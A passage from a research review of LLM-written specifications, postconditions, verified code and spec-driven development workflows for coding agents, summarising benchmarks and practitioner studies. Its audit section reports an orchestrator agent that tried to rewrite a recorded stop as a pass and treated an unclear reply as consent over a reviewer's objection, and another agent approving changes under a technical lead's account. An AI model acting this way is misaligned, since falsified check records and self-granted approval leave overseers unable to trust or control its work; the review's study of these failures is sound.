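*Beyond Postconditions* (2025) points out that without preconditions, an automatic tool can report bugs for inputs that the function was never meant to handle. A precondition that is too strict can make the tool miss bugs on valid inputs. *Spec-Harness* (2026) examines a generated specification for a function that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The precondition excluded valid characters such as "+", and the postcondition covered only lowercase letters, without specifying which capital letter to return. The checker accepted this specification, as well as a postcondition that is always true and so requires nothing.

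### How good generated postconditions are

Because a postcondition can be true but useless, Endres and colleagues measured two properties. They counted a postcondition as correct if the reference solution satisfied it on every test input. To measure whether it catches bugs, they collected wrong programs for each task, with a median of 55, and calculated

completeness = wrong programs rejected on at least one test input / all wrong programs.

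Being correct and catching wrong programs conflict to some extent as goals for a postcondition. On the HumanEval tasks, 63% of GPT-4's postconditions were correct with the standard prompt, and the correct ones caught 85% of the wrong programs on average. When the prompt asked for a simpler condition covering one aspect of the function, 77% were correct, but the correct ones caught only 52%. Many of the simpler conditions checked only the type of the output, such as whether it was a whole number. These type checks caught 27% of the wrong programs, while conditions that required part of the output to equal a specific expression caught 89%.

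The team also tried the method on 525 real bugs from Java projects. Postconditions from GPT-4 and the open model StarChat together caught 64 of them, or 12.2%. A bug counted as caught if a postcondition failed on the buggy code and passed on the repaired code. A developer looking for an unknown bug doesn't have the repaired code and would also have to deal with false alarms. Even with the better prompt, only 39% of GPT-4's postconditions for these projects were correct, or about half of those that compiled.

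Newer studies find a similar pattern. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) had 24 models write preconditions and postconditions for 40 new tasks. The models could generally produce valid ones, but checking them against a good test suite would make the results much more reliable. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) tested five models on 420 functions from 121 real Python and Java projects. It found a large gap between how often postconditions were correct and how often they were complete. The gap was wider for complex functions and for those that depend on other project code.

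### Code that comes with a proof

A proof can cover every possible input to a program, whereas a test checks only one. In verified code generation, the model writes a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification, and software called a verifier checks the proof. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models thousands of formal specifications. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in the proof language Lean. When the team inspected a sample of the successful programs, they found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. The proofs in these cases were valid, but they showed that the programs met a different specification from the one intended.

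Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, measured each stage separately on 1,006 programming-contest problems. Their best model, GPT-5.5, scored as follows:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Write the program from the description | 97.5% |
| Write the formal specification from the description | 57.2% |
| Write the proof, given the specification and the program | 13.8% |
| Do all three from the description | 6.8% |

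The proof figure is already out of date. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated 1,007 problems from the benchmark into Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The two results are not directly comparable, because GPT-5.5 had one attempt in Verus, while the Lean agents could submit up to 40. But for contest problems, writing the proof no longer seems to be the main obstacle.

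Writing the specification may still be difficult. In the Lean experiment, the benchmark supplied both the specifications and the programs, so its success doesn't change the 57.2% figure. Newer models may well be better than GPT-5.5 at writing specifications too, but proving more theorems isn't evidence that they are.

People also find it hard to check specifications by reading them. After human experts had reviewed the VeriContest specifications, Xie and colleagues turned most of the postconditions into runnable checks, tested them on wrong outputs, and found 60 that were incomplete. One task is to return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. Its postcondition accepted the impossible positions −9 and −8.

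The share of programs that a verifier accepts can therefore be misleading. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reran an earlier Dafny method with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. For those programs, the verifier checked properties such as termination, but not whether the program returned the right result. Most of the programs were correct, since 92.6% passed the HumanEval tests, but the proofs were hardly evidence of this. The examples in the prompt had no postconditions either, so the result reflects the method more than the model's ability.

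Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which requires a postcondition linked to a separate specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Possible causes include incomplete specifications and errors in the translation to Rust, the test software or the tests themselves. Of the 1,316 verified programs in the second set that passed the hidden tests, only 40.7% also passed stricter checks, which included whether the postcondition rejects wrong outputs.

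A proof shows that the program agrees with the formal statement, but someone still has to decide whether the statement matches what the user wanted. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) suggests a way to make this easier for Ansible, a tool for configuring computers. After checking the program against a formal version of the request, the system lists the choices that the request left open, such as who owns a new file or whether the program installs extra software. The user then only has to review these choices instead of the whole program.

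### When the tests repeat the misreading

A coding assistant often writes both the program and its tests, so both can contain the same mistake. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured the effect of this with five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They collected faulty programs that the models had written for three Python benchmarks. For each task, they chose the program that failed the fewest reference tests, excluding any that failed more than half.

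Tests that the models wrote in the same conversation, after the faulty program, detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests they wrote in a new conversation from the task description alone. The difference was statistically significant for all five models. A test detected a fault if the faulty program failed it and the reference solution passed.

Asking the model to reason step by step about the code, or to check its own tests, did not close the gap. Line coverage would not alert a developer to the problem, because the tests ran at least 95% of the program's lines on average in both conditions. The tests written from the description often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently, yet they detected more faults. The weakness of the other tests is therefore probably in their expected outputs.

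*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives the example of a function that compares two pieces of text. The model wrote a test that expected "true" when given the correct code, but one that expected "false" when given a buggy version, because "false" was what the buggy code returned.

Writing the tests first, in a separate conversation, is therefore an easy improvement, but tests written this way still missed three quarters of the faults. This is partly because the faults were selected for being hard to find. Another likely reason is that the model in a new conversation no longer has the faulty code but still has the sentence it misread. In the shared-elements task, a model that keeps repeats would write a program that returns [2, 2] and a test that checks for [2, 2]. The test would pass, and a user who wanted [2] would notice the mistake only by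 looking at the expected output.

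## Written specifications for coding agents on real projects

Unlike an approved test, the conversation in which the user explained what the program should do usually isn't kept in the project, so teammates can't review it and the next agent can't read it. Spec-driven development puts the explanation into files that the agent reads before it writes code. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found such files in more than 70,000 public repositories, almost all of them dating from 2025 or later. They point out that most of the evidence for the practice comes from companies that sell or promote the tools.

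### How a feature passes through Spec Kit, Kiro and plan modes

GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro both have the agent draft three documents before it writes code: a description of what the program should do, a plan for how to build it, and a list of tasks. Microsoft (2026), which owns GitHub, promotes Spec Kit as a structured way to turn requirements into plans, tasks and validation steps.

Suppose a user asks for a program to "sign people out when they leave a session idle". In Spec Kit's first step, Specify, the agent drafts requirements and acceptance criteria (the conditions the finished program must meet). It might propose that a session ends after 30 minutes without activity and that the next click leads to the sign-in page. It can also mark an open decision, such as whether an automatic page refresh counts as activity, as "NEEDS CLARIFICATION".

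The agent guessed the figure of 30 minutes, which the user never mentioned. The user can accept or change it when they read the draft, but if they don't read it, the guess becomes a requirement anyway.

In the second step, Plan, the agent works out which files to change and where to store the time of the last click. In the third, Tasks, it breaks the plan into a checklist of items such as recording the time, comparing it with the limit and adding tests. Then it writes the code. The user starts each step, so they can correct each document before the agent builds on it.

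The table compares these tools with OpenSpec, another popular one. Every row except the last is based on Agarwal and colleagues' summary of the tools' documentation. The last row is based on the repositories they studied.

| | Spec Kit | Kiro | OpenSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specification covers | One change | One feature | One feature, with a separate file for each change |
| Approval | The user starts each step | Between phases | Not required |
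| After the work | The team decides what to keep | The team updates the feature's specification | The tool merges the change into the feature's specification and archives the change file |
| Check against the code | On request, for each change | Optional tests based on the requirements | On request, for each change |
| Median length | 1,286 words | 877 words | 527 words per feature, 334 per open change |

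Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor also have plan modes, a lighter version of the same idea. The agent reads the project, proposes a plan in the conversation, and starts editing only after the user approves. For the idle session, a plan of a few lines may be enough, and nobody has to maintain it afterwards.

Teams also decide how long to keep the specification. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, distinguishes three levels. In "spec-first" work, the specification guides one task. In "spec-anchored" work, the team keeps it for later changes to the feature. In "spec-as-source" work, people edit only the specification, not the code. Every approach Böckeler found is spec-first, but many leave open what happens to the specification later.

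### What developers do with their specifications

Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built a tool of this kind, and analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments. They also assembled SpecMine, a corpus of 470,795 specification files from 73,030 repositories. The corpus includes homework, copied templates and 13,749 repositories from one app generator, so the team looked closely at only 266 repositories, each with at least ten stars on GitHub and at least ten commits (saved changes) to its specifications. OpenSpec accounts for 78% of the files in this sample, so the results may not apply to other tools.

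Most practitioners write specifications for large features but prompt the agent directly for small tasks, bugs and one-off scripts. One participant said that in an urgent case "there is no time for spec-driven development and the whole flow". The files fit this account, since a language model classified an estimated 82% of them as describing new features.

Spec Kit and OpenSpec tell users to keep implementation details out of the specification, but an estimated 77.6% of the specification files contain some. Most of these name things such as classes, functions, file paths or library versions. Some users add such details because they don't trust the agent with a difficult part, or because it can't know about an internal interface. The details can help with the current task, but reorganising the code later may make them wrong even if the program behaves the same.

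Approval also doesn't guarantee that anyone has read the specification closely. Seven of the interviewees read specifications in full, seven read them partially or skimmed them, and five left most of the review to agents. Those who read everything typically worked in organisations where several people review a specification. In the repository sample, 98.3% of the files had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the line-by-line comments on them. People may have discussed the files elsewhere, but the public record shows little human review.

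Nearly all participants relied on tests written by agents to check the code. An agent that misunderstands the task can repeat the same mistake in the code, the tests and any specification it drafts.

### How specifications and code drift apart

Agarwal and colleagues use a similar example of an idle session to distinguish two problems. In implementation drift, the agent departs from the specification, for example by programming a limit of 60 minutes when the specification sets 30. In spec decay, the specification goes out of date, for example because the team later decides on 60 minutes and changes only the code. Eight of the 21 participants described implementation drift and seven described spec decay.

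Decay is harder to catch because a small change can affect specifications that nobody has open. For example, a new "stay signed in" option might contradict the idle-session document without anyone looking at that document. Participants mostly described checking code against specifications when they completed a change. This can catch places where the agent departed from the current document, but not later decay. The study did not establish whether any of the tools keeps checking after that.

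Seven participants had a way to detect drift, such as scheduled reviews by an agent or automatic tests of the whole program. These checks took effort, and one participant's verification command worked only about half the time. Even a reliable check shows only that the code and the document disagree, so someone still has to know whether 30 or 60 minutes is right.

Microsoft's *Engineering the Frontier Firm* claims that specifications evolve with the project and stay in sync with the code and tests. Microsoft is a vendor, and the interviews suggest this is more of an aim than a usual result.

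The repository data don't show how common decay is. In the sample, 81.5% of the files have only one recorded commit, but many are archived OpenSpec changes that nobody is supposed to update. Among the OpenSpec files meant to stay current, 47.4% have one commit and 30.2% have three or more. A file may have only one recorded commit because the feature it describes never changed, or because the file moved and its history lost the earlier commits.

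An outdated document may be worse than none if agents follow it. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites an experiment with 320 runs of Claude Code and Codex using outdated instruction files. Unless the prompt contained a correction, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file rather than the existing code. Instruction files differ from specifications, but an agent could make the same mistake with an outdated specification.

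### What EPIC asks developers to make explicit

A template provides a heading for acceptance criteria but doesn't help the user judge whether the criteria are good enough. To address this, Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, derived ten dimensions of quality from an international standard for software requirements, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, and the guidance of nine specification tools. The dimensions include whether a requirement is unambiguous and whether someone can verify it.

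The team then scored the documents of 114 open-source projects from 0 to 3 on each dimension. For each dimension, it selected roughly the top fifth of the projects, or slightly more, and identified what their authors did well. This produced a list of 40 practices, and a review of 30 blogs, guides and similar sources added no others.

EPIC stands for Expressive, Precise, Interpretable and Compartmentalized, the four groups into which the practices fall. Here is how some of them might apply to the idle session:

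| What EPIC asks for | Example |
|---|---|
| A measurable limit | The session must end after 30 minutes without a click |
| A way to check it | A click after 31 minutes must lead to the sign-in page |
| Behaviour when something fails | If the program can't read the time of the last click, the user must sign in again |
| Exceptional cases | The program must save an unfinished form before it ends the session |
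| Exclusions | This change must not affect the mobile app |
| Open decisions | Does an automatic page refresh count as activity? |
| Design kept separate | The plan, not the specification, names the database |

Of 15 practitioners who rated the practices, a majority endorsed every one. Fourteen agreed with using consistent, binding wording. One explained that their team writes "must" because an agent could treat "should" as optional. But one participant thought current models could work out measurable limits themselves, and another doubted that anyone would read all the material agents generate to link requirements to code.

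Projects with better specifications also had fewer commits labelled as bug fixes. The median share was 11.8% in the top third of projects and 20.4% in the bottom third. This is weak evidence that the specifications prevented bugs. The rank correlation was only −0.21, and an automatic tool found nearly the same number of bugs per line in both groups. The top projects also had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3 in the bottom third, so the difference may come from having more people to write documents and review code. The bug-fix measure counted commit messages that began with words such as "fix", so it depends partly on how a team words its messages. Claudino and colleagues treat these results as a source of hypotheses.

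### Controlled comparisons

In the largest comparison, agents did better with a separate specification phase, but the setting was unusual. In *SpecFirst*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the documentation of 200 existing command-line programs and asked them to write a new version of each. The agents could run the original programs but not see their code. In one condition, a single agent explored the program and wrote the new version in one process. In the other, one agent explored the program and wrote a specification, and a second agent wrote the code from that specification.

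The share of hidden tests passed rose from 59.0% to 65.1% with GPT-5.5, from 33.7% to 40.8% with Qwen3.5-397B, and from 39.1% to 41.8% with GPT-5.4-mini. With GPT-5.5, the number of programs that passed at least 90% of their tests rose from 11 to 33 out of 200.

Part of the benefit may come from having the findings in a file. In one baseline run, GPT-5.5 saw a complete list of function groups early on but never referred to six of them again and left them out of the program, which caused 126 tests to fail. A written list could have prevented this. But the first agent also did extra work. With GPT-5.5, the two agents together exercised 60.3% of the original program's code, compared with 55.1% for the single agent.

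The team argues that more computation alone wouldn't have helped, because the single agents stopped on their own after using 2% to 18% of their allowed steps. But an agent told to keep exploring might also have improved without writing a specification, and the experiment didn't test this. The experiment also had an unusually good source of answers, because running the original program would show what it did with any input. A team adding an idle-session limit has no finished version to run.

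*SWE-Proof* (2026) comes closer to separating the content of a specification from the effort of writing one. Its agents solved 85.0% of a set of real software issues without a formal specification. When they wrote their own specification and verified a program against it, the rate did not improve with any of three verification tools. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, the rate rose to between 94.0% and 96.2%. The extra work of specifying and proving therefore didn't help by itself, but supplying a correct specification did, perhaps partly because it settled points that the issue left open. The specifications were mathematical, so the result may not fully apply to those written in ordinary language.

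Writing down what is out of scope can help, and in one pilot study a few lines in the prompt were enough. In that study, by Qu and colleagues and summarised by Abdo and Brom, Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 never acted outside the request in 76 scenarios when the prompt ended with the permitted and excluded actions. Without those lines, it did so in 17.1% of the runs.

In *Spec Kit Agents*, Taghavi and Bhavani (2026) compared Spec Kit with direct implementation on 32 feature requests for five open-source projects. The agents used MiniMax-M2.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 rated the results from 1 to 5. They also tested a version of each workflow with automatic steps that searched the project for relevant facts before each phase and checked the agent's output afterwards.

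| Project | Direct implementation | Spec Kit | Spec Kit with extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 3.46 | 3.51 | 3.66 |
| FastAPI | 3.21 | 3.10 | 3.52 |
| Airflow | 3.75 | 3.35 | 3.44 |
| Dexter | 3.65 | 3.90 | 4.00 |
| Plausible | 3.30 | 3.48 | 3.64 |
| Strapi | 3.25 | 3.61 | 3.69 |

Spec Kit alone raised the average score by 0.05 points but lowered scores on two of the five projects. Direct implementation with the extra checks scored 3.50, about the same as Spec Kit. The Spec Kit runs had up to 90 minutes, compared with 40 for direct implementation, so even the small difference could come from extra computation. The reported significance test covers only the effect of adding the checks to Spec Kit.

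It is also unclear how much the model's ratings mean. In a blinded comparison of six pairs of results, people preferred plain Spec Kit in 19 votes and the version with extra checks in 8, with 33 ties, although the model had rated the version with checks higher. The same paper reports that the checks raised the success rate on SWE-bench Lite from 56.5% to 58.2%, but those agents skipped the specification documents, so this result doesn't test Spec Kit's main idea.

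No one corrected the specifications in any of these experiments, and plans in the Spec Kit runs were approved automatically. The experiments therefore test whether an agent benefits from writing documents for itself, not whether a user can correct the agent through those documents. The template experiment by Onagh and Nayebi is better evidence on what people contribute, although its tasks were much smaller than a feature in a real project.

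### An audit of nine features and two single cases

Abdo and Brom studied a workflow with much stricter controls than Spec Kit's. A person must approve each document before the next stage. A reviewing agent looks for defects on a fixed list, and a coding agent may change only the files listed in its task. After each group of tasks, a coordinating agent, called the orchestrator, checks whether any unlisted files have changed and is supposed to stop if they have.

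The records cover nine features in seven projects from September and October 2026, mostly with Claude Opus 5. Five of the nine produced books, a research dossier or a research paper rather than software. The researchers had designed the workflow and were its only users.

Their reviewing agent reported at least one problem serious enough to block the work in 15 of 20 documents on first review. Common complaints were technical claims without evidence and acceptance criteria that depended on opinion. This suggests that first drafts need checking, but nobody confirmed how many of the problems were real. Also, only five of the reviewer's 111 reports were clean, although its instructions describe a clean report as the usual result.

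The coding agent mostly kept to its permitted files, and the orchestrator recorded one undeclared change by the agent in the project folder. The orchestrator was less reliable. It flagged 11 of 247 checks, often because of file synchronisation or the researchers' own requests, but stopped the work for only four of them. In another case, it recorded a stop and then tried to rewrite the entry as a pass. The main weakness is that the orchestrator ran the checks, judged the results and decided whether to obey the rule.

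At the approval step, the orchestrator also treated an unclear reply as consent. It had asked whether to keep a chapter's figures or replace them with openly licensed ones, and the researchers replied with a request to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The orchestrator then added tasks to replace the figures. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved them, but the orchestrator went ahead within two minutes. The researchers later had it reverse the change.

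The study didn't compare its workflow with a simpler one, so it can't show whether the documents, the approvals or the repeated reviews improved the results. It does show that agents don't always follow written rules. A stop that the software imposes would be harder for an agent to ignore.

Single cases show what is possible, but they make it even harder to tell what caused the result. Abdo and Brom describe a case study by Abenhaim in which an agent restructured part of a program with 717,725 lines of code. The agent refined the specification in 14 rounds and checked the code against it in 17 more. It fixed 201 defects before a person ran the program. Repeated checking may have mattered as much as the specification, and there was no second attempt without a specification for comparison.

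In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) had a language model write a 926-word specification for a coding agent. Claude Code built the agent from it, and that agent built another version of itself from the same text. A short document can therefore be enough to produce a working program. But coding agents are a familiar kind of program, so the models could probably fill in many missing details from their training. Their training would help less with a company's private rules.

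### Whether reviewing a specification saves work

Supporters argue that a specification lets people find a misunderstanding while it is still easy to correct. In *Spec-Driven Development*, Piskala (2026) wants the specification to be the main source of truth, so that developers don't have to infer a program's purpose from its code. In the idle-session example, changing 30 minutes to 60 means editing one number in the specification, but making the change later may mean editing the code, the tests and the help page. One toolmaker in the practice study found it much easier to read a concise specification than to review code.

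Critics say the documents are often too long. Böckeler also reports agents that ignore instructions and too much overhead for small tasks. Participants in the practice study made similar complaints. One estimated that planning used 80% of their tokens, and another described an agent that "just goes off the rails" despite the specification. A team on Reddit reported that spec-driven work used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team could not prove that the code was better.

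Both sides can be right about different tasks. If writing and reviewing a specification takes s extra minutes, a misunderstanding costs r minutes to repair, and the specification lowers the chance of one by p, it saves time when

p × r > s.

Suppose the specification takes 20 minutes. If a misunderstanding would waste two hours, the specification has to lower the risk of one by more than about 17 percentage points to save time overall. If the repair would take only 15 minutes, the specification can't save time overall even if it prevents every misunderstanding. This fits most practitioners' habit of reserving specifications for larger features, although the calculation leaves out any later benefit to teammates.

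The saving also depends on a competent reader. In *Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents*, Tanaka, Igaki and colleagues (2026) describe a student course in which agents drafted the documents and developers had to check them at each step. They conclude that this takes more expertise than prompting an agent and looking at the result. A student who doesn't know what a session is can approve the 30-minute limit without being able to judge whether it is right.

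An official approval may not involve a human reader. Abdo and Brom cite a study of a fintech startup that required someone other than the author to review each code change. For 71 of 263 changes, the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account. The study concerned code, but an agent could approve a specification in the same way.

Most of the interviewees said that specifications made their agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this from improvements in the models during the same period. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that writing a specification may help because it makes users decide what they want before handing over the work. If so, a plan mode or a few good questions might help as much as a long document. They propose testing this by comparing three groups: people who write a specification that the agent receives, people who write one that is withheld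 from the agent, and people who write none.
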